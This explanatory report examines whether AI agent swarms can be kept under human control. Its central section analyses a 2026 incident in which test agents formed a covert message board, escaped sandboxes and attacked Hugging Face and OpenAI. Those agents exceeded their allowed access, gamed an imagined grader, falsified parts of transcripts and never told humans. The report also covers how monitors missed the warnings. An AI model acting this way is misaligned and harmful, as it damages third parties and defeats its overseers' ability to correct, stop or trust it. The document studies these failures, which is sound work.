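# Can a swarm of cooperating AI agents be kept under human control?

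## What an AI agent swarm is and what controlling it would mean

An AI agent swarm is a population of AI agents that exchange information and work towards shared or overlapping goals. Each agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, running inside software that lets it take many steps on its own, such as searching the web, writing and running code, and sending messages. Companies now run hundreds of these agents at a time and, in a few cases, ten thousand. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were being tested on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, without a person directing the individual steps. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem in mathematics.

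A swarm is under human control if people can set its goals, see what it does, correct it and stop it. People who disagree about "control" are often thinking of different ones of these abilities, and often of different kinds of swarm.

### How one agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A chatbot does this once and waits for the next question. An agent performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

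The difference is the fairly ordinary software around the model. Caimito's *What an AI Agent Actually Is* (2026), an essay by the software consultant Stephan Schwab, describes an agent as a model inside a loop with tools, permissions, memory and a stop condition. The software sends the model a goal, a list of tools and the record of everything so far. The model returns text, which may include requests for actions such as opening a file or running a program. If the agent's permissions allow it, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. The loop repeats, sometimes thousands of times, until the model returns a message that the task is finished or the software stops it.

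A model can read only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. On a long task, the software therefore has the model summarize its work and start again from the summary. That summary and any files the agent saves are its memory. Because every pass through the loop costs money, the agent's operators also set a budget by capping the time, the number of steps or the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The agent stops when the budget runs out, even if the work is unfinished.

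An instance is one running copy of a model. A thousand agents may all be instances of the same model, in which case they share everything that training fixed and differ only in their records.

Schwab uses this description to argue that words such as "want", "escape" and "deceive" present an operating failure as a story about a machine's character, and draw attention away from the access and permissions that people gave it. He grants that the risks are real. Avoiding such words is good advice, but it settles less about control than it might seem to, because a system without desires can still be very hard to stop.

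### Three ways of joining agents together

Connecting agents takes little more than giving each one a tool to post messages and a tool to read them. A message from another agent then appears as text in the receiving agent's record, alongside the user's instructions and whatever that agent has read on the web. Control depends on who divides the work and who owns the agents sending and receiving the messages.

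In an orchestrated swarm, one agent or program, the orchestrator, splits up the job, assigns the parts and collects the results. To search a thousand contracts for a certain clause, an orchestrator might give twenty each to fifty agents and merge their reports. The agents would not need to communicate with each other. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI presented multi-agent work in roughly this style at its 2025 developer conference, with a lot of fixed architecture and formal hierarchy. This design gives people an obvious place to watch the swarm and intervene.

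A self-organised swarm has no such place. Its agents work out who does what by communicating with each other, and the July attack is the best-known example. OpenAI had put its agents in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside, and expected each to do its task alone. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* recounts that the agents found a way to communicate, formed workstreams, divided the labour and shared what they discovered. Nobody at OpenAI had drawn up a chart of this organisation.

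In an open population, the agents have different owners. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's sales agent and pay through a bank's payment agent. No one person can read the instructions of all three or switch them all off. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn't Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that a human reviewer can't follow the most advanced agents step by step, because they work fast, handle large volumes of data and deal with unknown third parties, often other agents. It proposes separate monitoring systems that report to people "above the loop", who supervise the agents without reviewing each step. The article gives no measurements, but the ownership problem it points to is real enough. The term "swarm" fits an open population only loosely, since its members' goals overlap in part but sometimes conflict.

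### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest group of agents that a company has publicly described in detail is the one behind OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer.

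OpenAI's staff launched their agents on this and other open problems on September 1, 2026. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of the question, some aimed at a proof and others at a disproof. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations (the same equations without viscosity) in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents off the other prize problems, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the others. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of some 10,000 agents running at the same time reached the answer that smooth flow can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Work on Navier–Stokes alone had produced 2.7 million messages, an average of more than eight a second.

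Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair. People chose the problem, put together the groups, reallocated effort and decided that groups should share findings. The agents settled among themselves what happened inside a group, where they exchanged eight messages a second.

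The proof had not been fully verified independently, at least according to reporting from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, spent 17 hours rewriting it in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step, and the proof passed. But in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he did not think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper, "certainly not on the human side". The Clay institute had not formally recognised the proof either, according to Politis' *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem in 88 Hours*. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, in connection with two later proofs, that Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement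 is the real problem. Mathematics is about the most favourable case for checking a swarm's work, because few other jobs come with a program that rejects every false step.

Anthropic's internal platform runs more agents than that, roughly 30,000 at a time. That total is not necessarily the size of a swarm, because agents that work on separate tasks and exchange no messages do not form one.

### Trained cooperation and the scaling argument

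Agents did not always work together well. In June 2025 Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who has become the public face of this work, compared the AIs of the day to cavemen, isolated and without the benefits of civilisation. He thought researchers had relied on methods with too much hand-holding. By the autumn of 2026 he had described OpenAI's new approach in interviews, which Understanding AI summarises. The company now trains its models partly in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown called this training very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He attributes the eventual success mainly to more general and more powerful models, and has not said what else changed.

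This matters for control because the model itself has learned to cooperate, whereas cooperation used to be a feature of the product built around it. An operator who starts a thousand separate copies of such a model can no longer assume they will stay separate.

One reason to build a swarm is that it looks like a way to get better answers by using more computing power at the moment of use. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did this by producing thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answered, which made it far more capable than earlier models. The approach has since been called "inference scaling". A swarm may also get around the limits of a single context window, since each agent can hold a different piece of the problem. For these reasons, people at OpenAI and elsewhere have talked of a new scaling law, meaning a regular relation between the resources that go into a system and its performance.

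The evidence that adding agents improves results is mixed. Understanding AI reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Brown said that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit" for the Navier–Stokes result to the multi-agent method. A thousand agents might have done nearly as well as ten thousand, but the experiment was too expensive to run. When OpenAI released 372 further groups of mathematical results in October 2026, nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. By contrast, a September paper from Microsoft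 Research and the University of California, Berkeley, also described by Understanding AI, found that teams of agents outscored single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had ample time and resources. Every solo agent failed one of the tasks. These are a few examples, and nobody yet knows how far they generalise.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how quickly the returns from adding agents diminish. He uses λ, a parameter that economists who study research teams call "stepping on toes". In the usual formula, the rate of progress grows with the number of workers N as N^λ. If λ is 1, ten thousand agents work ten thousand times as fast as one. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which is about the same as for human teams. If that held up to ten thousand agents, the swarm would work between 100 and about 630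 times as fast as a single agent. Total agent time grows as N^(1−λ), so the swarm would use 100 times as much agent time as a single agent doing the same job if λ were 0.5, and about 16 times as much if λ were 0.7.

On present evidence, the main advantage of a big swarm is speed, which is a problem for anyone who has to supervise it. A company that could wait would often do as well with ten agents, so the companies with a reason to run thousands are the ones in a hurry.

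### Control as setting and getting goals

Writers on AI risk often use the phrase "loss of control" but seldom say what people would lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, people don't control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever they do. Someone who wins a fair lottery didn't control the result either, because they had no reliable way to win.

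They separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach the goal, and they list what the entity needs. The entity must be able to set goals and set them again when they fail. Its system must run a control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, a condition cyberneticists call requisite variety. The goals of the system's parts must fit the goals of the whole.

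Each of the four abilities is more demanding when applied to a swarm. Setting goals includes changing them halfway through, and the new instruction has to reach every agent, including any that other agents have started. Observing means learning what the group is doing from a flow of messages that no person could read. Correcting means changing the group's behaviour while the change still matters, and stopping means stopping the whole swarm. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military systems, describes a hypothetical failure to stop. An operator suspends an AI logistics system and the main screen confirms the order, but an agent to which the system had delegated work keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time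 that the mission requires.

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A shepherd with a dog can control a flock without commanding each sheep. By the same reasoning, a company can control a swarm without knowing what each agent is doing at a given moment.

They also use a less familiar definition of control, in which people are in control when they can get what they want, and command over the machine is only one means to that. Their example is Klarna, a payments company that handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant, saw service quality fall in unusual cases and had to start hiring people again. Klarna could have switched the assistant off at any time, but it still lost control in this sense because it wasn't getting the good service it wanted. The example is a useful warning, but the definition also covers a great deal of bad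 management that has nothing to do with swarms. When people ask whether a swarm can be controlled, they usually mean something narrower, which is power over the system itself.

The paper's section on coordinated groups is about human groups, namely firms, governments and the international system. Such a group is made up of smaller entities that set their own goals. It can lose control when its members' goals drift from the common goal, when its loop of sensing and acting breaks, or when it runs out of capacity. One of the paper's cases is a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in 2026, for which a generative AI tool reportedly supplied a slogan that the public took as mockery of the victims of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some had signed without opening the attachments.

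Chin and colleagues explain why such failures are fairly rare among human staff. No employer specifies a task completely, so employees fill the gaps with tacit knowledge, including the rule that one does not embarrass the company. AI systems have much less of this knowledge. The framework can cover AI agents because it allows anything with sufficiently goal-directed behaviour to count as an entity. But it leaves the game theory of many interacting agents to future work, and one cannot assume that a group of AIs has the shared common sense that holds a human group together.

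### Losing control, and some neighbouring ideas

In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. The panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in September 2026. According to the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief counts control as lost when "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system".

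The word "reliably" means that one success proves little. The panel applies this point to the July attack, saying that people's success in halting it is no assurance that they can keep more capable agents under control. The word "or" is ambiguous. On a strict reading, people have lost control only when they can do none of the three things, while on a loose reading, losing the ability to do any one of them is enough.

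Three concepts are closely related to control. One is alignment, the property of reliably pursuing the objectives that the developers intended. A perfectly aligned swarm might do only good even though no one could stop it, and tight restrictions might keep a badly aligned one under control. Chin and colleagues treat a fit between goals as one part of control, which seems right, since every misaligned agent adds to what the other means of control must handle.

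Human oversight means that people watch a system's behaviour and have the power to step in. It is also only one part of control, and the seven Starbucks approvers show how little it can achieve on a busy day.

Containment keeps a system inside a boundary. An agent that pursues the wrong goal in a sealed sandbox is contained, but nobody is directing it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. Verma also argues that people cannot contain or control a system without being able to see what it is doing.

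Loss of control can be active or passive. It is active when the system's own behaviour defeats the controls, for instance when an agent gets past a restriction or conceals what it has done. In the passive form, the controls still work but people stop using them meaningfully because the system is too fast, complicated or convenient to question. The Hindustan Times makes a similar distinction between sudden events, such as an agent escaping a test environment, and gradual ones caused by unnoticed drift and weakening human monitoring. These distinctions mostly overlap, but active loss of control could also be gradual, for example if an agent weakened a restriction over months.

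Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, says that people could lose control when a system has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue it, and operates in surroundings that let it do so. These conditions describe active loss of control. Passive loss of control can happen without a misaligned goal. For example, a manager who approves a thousand agents' reports without reading them is heading toward it even if the agents do exactly as instructed.

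### A company, a market and a computer virus

These definitions were written with AI in mind, and it is worth trying them on things that people already understand.

Chin and colleagues describe a delivery firm that sets routes and schedules but leaves the driving to its drivers, who have goals of their own. The firm steers them with rules and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target. Managers notice when parcels arrive late and can change a route or dismiss a driver, and the owners can close the business. Nobody directs each turn of the wheel, but the firm is still under control at the level its owners care about. Someone could likewise control a swarm without knowing every detail of what it does. The firm's control does depend on staff responding to rules and bonuses in roughly the expected way.

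A market is a harder case. People can observe it very well because prices are public, and an exchange can stop it, at least for a while, by suspending trading. But nobody sets the market's goal, and a government that taxes, lends and regulates still cannot choose the price of wheat and count on getting it. The market is under control on the strict reading of the UN panel's definition, because somebody can stop it, but on the loose reading nobody has ever controlled it. Some social theorists would say the same of every social system. Chin and colleagues discuss two who hold that outsiders can only perturb such systems, never command them. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who watches a system and shapes its conditions so that it reliably produces the desired outcome is in control, imperfectly but meaningfully. That is persuasive as long as the desired outcome is one that shaping conditions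 can produce. A government may well control whether there is bread in the shops even though nobody controls the price. An open population of agents looks much more like a market than like the delivery firm.

A computer virus is not under control on either reading. It does exactly what its author programmed it to do, with no intelligence or goal of its own. But once copies have spread to other people's machines, the author cannot find them all, change them or recall them. Any one copy is easy to delete, but deleting all of them may be impossible. So control can be lost without disobedience, and being able to stop any single member of a group does not guarantee being able to stop the whole group.

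### Three claims that get confused

People who argue about swarms tend to confuse three claims. The first is that a swarm is controllable, meaning that the available means can bring it to the states its controllers want and keep it there. The second is that it is uncontrollable, meaning that no available means could do this. The third is that its controllability is unproven, meaning that nobody has shown the available means are good enough, so nobody is entitled to assume they are.

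Each needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone who says that a swarm is controllable has to specify which swarm, who controls it, at what level and by what means, and then show that those means work when the agents' behaviour departs from the plan. The Navier–Stokes run provides some evidence of control, because staff moved agents from one problem to another in the middle of the work and the agents took up the new one. But OpenAI reports no resistance and describes no test designed to provoke any, so the run is evidence only for the case where agents don't resist.

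To show that swarms are uncontrollable, one would need a reason to think that every feasible safeguard must fail, including those nobody has built yet. The July attack shows only that one set of safeguards failed against one group of agents, and people did eventually stop the attack.

"Unproven" is a much weaker claim, and the UN panel goes no further. Its brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, was blunter when its preliminary report appeared in July 2026. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes her as saying that "control is not guaranteed" and that no expert can promise that the most advanced systems will do as instructed.

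Calling control of a swarm "unproven" has to mean that nobody has demonstrated it through tests that the controls could have failed, under conditions like those of real use, and as severe as the possible harm warrants. If the word meant only the lack of a mathematical proof, it would apply to nearly everything, including companies and armies, and Chin and colleagues concede that there can never be full assurance that a system will not fail. Aviation works to a similar standard of demonstration. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, cites it as a place to start, but adds that such practices may not be enough for agents that become more capable and harder to monitor. A demonstration would also have to be repeated for each year's new model and for much larger swarms, since a test of ten agents would be weak evidence about ten thousand.

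## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The July attack was an unplanned test of one company's controls on a large group of agents. It is unusually well documented, because two long accounts came out on August 26, 2026. They are OpenAI's technical report and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices with the agents' messages and transcripts. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but disagree on a few important points.

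### The first message board

The incident began in training, two months before the attack. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but its sandbox blocked the internet. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get out through an internal service that agents use to fetch software packages. It failed, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note in the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own. At first, they didn't need to hack anything to do this because OpenAI had given all the agents the same login to the service.

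By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on what they had read on this improvised message board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the traffic to a cybersecurity test and worked out that its agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the volume of traffic knocked the service offline late on July 4.

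Staff then found the intrusion, took the service down, and replaced it on July 6 with a fresh copy, which erased every message on the board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the board existed or see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI approved restarting the tests on July 7.

The repair did not change the models. OpenAI says that the research model behind most of the later attack was trained while the board and the internet access were available. Agents running that model soon encountered a similar service again.

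### From an impossible task to an attack

The tests that restarted on July 7 came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a target program with a specified weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that serves as proof of success. Many of the tasks are impossible because the weakness cannot yield the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate the share at roughly 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

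OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in a separate sandbox and some with budgets that lasted for days. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were instances of an internal research model trained for persistence and collaboration. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

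On July 8, agents stuck on impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents in the package service. One of them asked for help there around 23:00 UTC. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, including by attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their computed flags and received full marks.

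The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping that data stored there would reveal how the grader worked. On July 10, they found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed on the internet. Early on July 11, one agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and that afternoon another ran its own commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board joined in, up from about 20% before the first success. About 700 agents took part overall. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

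### What the agents were after

In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Fortune (2026) gave much the same account a week later and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues came to a different view by studying the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. They had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 agents included information about the grader, or access to it, among their reasons, and 89 included solutions or other agents' transcripts. When asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the system chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time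 to check these labels carefully, and they note that a transcript could be useful for either purpose.

OpenAI's August report still describes the episode as an attempt to steal answers. The investigators' version fits the sequence of events better, because the agents could already compute every flag and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. It is also more worrying, because a group that learns how to fool the grader can invalidate every test result, not only those for which it has stolen answers.

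The same aim led agents to tamper with the records of what they had done. At least a fifth of those studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and the investigators found that agents had falsified some of the output in 96 transcripts, roughly 7%. Every falsification they found was a small, obvious test. The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated grader and hardly ever about deceiving people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, yet the investigators found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record, but neither report establishes whether they do.

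### How they divided the work

The board had no orchestrator at first, but several agents later took on that role. The most active one before the attack called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the last part of the name). It had the same task as the agent that founded the board but a much larger budget, so the founder handed over its notes. While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Investigators sampled 30 agents and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Other coordinators emerged during the attack on Hugging Face and assigned agents to particular "lanes".

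The agents also developed rules. They posted holds and vetoes, named owners for shared resources, set up personal mailboxes, and began to sign messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. When the owner of an important file went silent, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then stepped in.

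At other times the coordination was poor. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Others confidently predicted when their machines would reset, based on very little data, and were wrong. During the days that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way past the grader they had imagined. The investigators could not say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

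Some of the work required agents to put their own tasks at risk. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments from which they might not recover. In one message, a volunteer was asked to confirm that it accepted "permadeath". An agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated over a similar request, reasoned that its chances were "maybe already near zero", and agreed. But the agent that had invented one type of experiment set up its own version and then deleted it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its result too high.

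### What the objectors did

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

There were a few exceptions. One agent recognised malicious activity and chose not to take part. Another refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. In a third case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and requested the board's consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first one complied. So one agent's objection could stop another, at least when the other had asked for consent.

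In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others noted that there was no user to tell and did not look for another route. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. This is discouraging for operators who hope that well-behaved agents will report the others, although OpenAI's test was not designed to encourage reporting.

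### Who noticed, and when

Accounts of the detection differ because they refer to different events. Hugging Face detected the intruders on its own systems, cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the incident on July 16. It did not yet know whose agents they were. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally.

The August report suggests that claim is overstated. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI started its own investigation after an alarm on July 19 about agents breaking into its systems. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of an intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we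 have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the same exchange, which OpenAI had described at the Black Hat security conference in August. OpenAI had noticed a problem by itself, but it needed Hugging Face's information to identify it, a week after the attack had ended.

The delay is much longer when counted from the first missed warning sign. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The public waited even longer to learn about the message board, an important part of the story. The July 21 disclosure did not mention it, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates OpenAI's first public account of it to August 5.

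### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

Agents also attacked the company that ran them. On July 9, one planted a doctored copy of a trusted program in the package service to get the machine it was targeting to load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On July 13, agents gained administrator rights to the rebuilt service.

The more serious intrusion came on July 19, after most of the agents from the first wave had gone. Agents running a different internal model used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service to regain administrator rights. The same day, agents took control of the machine the service ran on and then the surrounding cluster. They used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (stored passwords, keys and the like), including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*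 that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The technical report describes the model behind the renewed access as a distinct model from Astra's family, with different later training.

The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC. The agents were reading secrets at 14:43 and had full control of an underlying machine by 15:59. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

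OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face attack and says it contributed nothing to that attack. But the later agents used keys that the earlier ones had left behind, and ending every agent in the first wave would not have removed those keys. A swarm can therefore give its successors a head start even after all its members have stopped running.

### Which controls failed and which held

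The instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness or fail the task. The agents discussed this rule at length and then worked hard to get around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this behaviour misaligned with the goals of their tasks. But the rule made many tasks impossible to complete honestly, and OpenAI had trained its research model not to give up. Once the agents were on the board, OpenAI was also no longer the only one setting their goals, because the agents gave one another assignments, which they may have taken for instructions.

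Containment failed in two ways, since agents reached both the internet and each other. The July 6 repairs blocked the known route, and three attempts that day to reach outside addresses through the service failed. Agents then found another way out about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

OpenAI had evidence of what the agents were doing but did not use it in time. The agents reasoned about their actions in readable text, but OpenAI's monitoring of such text had concentrated on coding agents inside the company, not on research runs. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate itself, after it knew what to look for.

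Even reading the records afterwards was difficult. Wijk and colleagues could not have covered the transcripts in the time available without AI help, so they used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, provided by OpenAI, to have instances of GPT-5.6 Sol read them. These instances made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators say they can't rule out deliberate deception by these instances, though they noticed none.

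It is not fully clear what stopped the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect that an external process ended them, because the agents had not been discussing a moment when many budgets would run out together. OpenAI says nobody there knew about the attack yet, so if its staff or software ended those agents, it was for some other reason. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Some of them mistook the lockout for an outage and waited.

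Hugging Face's lockout held, and so did its protection against code changes. An agent drafted a change, but it never went into use. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI's shutdown also worked, but slowly. On July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked the ExploitGym test from running. By July 23 they believed they had shut down every workload using the research models, but on July 29 they found and shut down one more version.

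The incident did not test the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products, because they were off. In preliminary experiments afterward, OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. If that result holds up, the risk of similar incidents depends a good deal on whether a company runs its research models as carefully as its products.

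### A collective, a cheat or an open door

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorization. On this reading, the danger lies in the group, which did things its members could not have done alone. For example, a single agent cannot find out what happens after it submits its answer, because it has stopped running by then, but a group can if one member arranges for the information to reach the others. If this reading is right, the same agents on the same tasks would have done far less damage without a way to communicate, and a larger group would have done more.

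OpenAI's main explanation of the motives is the more ordinary one of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. Single models have done this for years. When OpenAI reviewed its research model's training, it found that cheating and the probing of infrastructure had both increased over time and had sometimes earned rewards. Unauthorized communication had stayed about as frequent but had become more serious, which OpenAI believes grew out of the model's training in cooperation. The difficulty of the tasks also seems to have mattered a great deal, since 93% of those discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. If this explanation is right, a persistent model with an impossible task will cause trouble even when it is alone, as the agent of May 8 did.

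A third explanation attributes the incident mostly to poor security. Thousands of agents shared one login and one service, strangers had left working passwords on the internet, and staff did not follow up on alarms. A patient human intruder could have exploited all of this. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. If this explanation is right, proper isolation would have prevented the incident whatever the models had learned. OpenAI accepts a good part of this explanation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company regards the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. But staff did tighten the isolation on July 6, and it lasted two days. It is hard to say what "proper" isolation would be against intruders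 that keep finding unknown flaws.

The explanations are compatible, because each accounts for a different part of what happened. Reward hacking explains why the agents started, and weak isolation explains why they got so far. The size and speed of the attack are hard to explain unless the agents acted as a group. Several of the agents that volunteered to make sacrifices had already concluded that they could not pass, so they had little to lose by helping. That weakens what looks like the best evidence that the agents had come to value the group for its own sake. There is little need to suppose that the swarm had a purpose of its own, since hundreds of agents had the same problem and training had made it easy for them to cooperate.

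The 1,200 or so agents on the board were a small minority of the at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. But among agents already established on the board, participation in the attack rose above 90%. A low rate of misbehaviour among agents that work alone may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave once the few that misbehave can recruit the rest.

### What the investigators could not examine

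The evidence for these explanations is uneven. OpenAI limited the independent investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, the intrusion of July 19, or whether the agents would have done something worse. The account of reward hacking in training therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

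OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, but they admit that they made some decisions about the text partly to keep companies willing to invite outside researchers. On the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes.

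According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would want a fuller inquiry to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. This could take weeks or months. The most informative experiment would be to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a message board, and then again on solvable tasks. Neither August report describes such an experiment. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers.

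## The argument that a swarm is a tool its owners can control

People who blame the July attack mainly on poor security tend to think of a swarm as a powerful tool that somebody set up badly. The argument for this view is serious and has five premises, though no single writer makes all of them. First, the owners of a swarm control its machines, credentials and power supply. Second, the agents have no aims beyond those that people give them. Third, designers can divide a job among narrow systems that are unlikely to conspire. Fourth, people already direct organisations of thousands without watching each member. Fifth, societies have brought dangerous technologies under control before.

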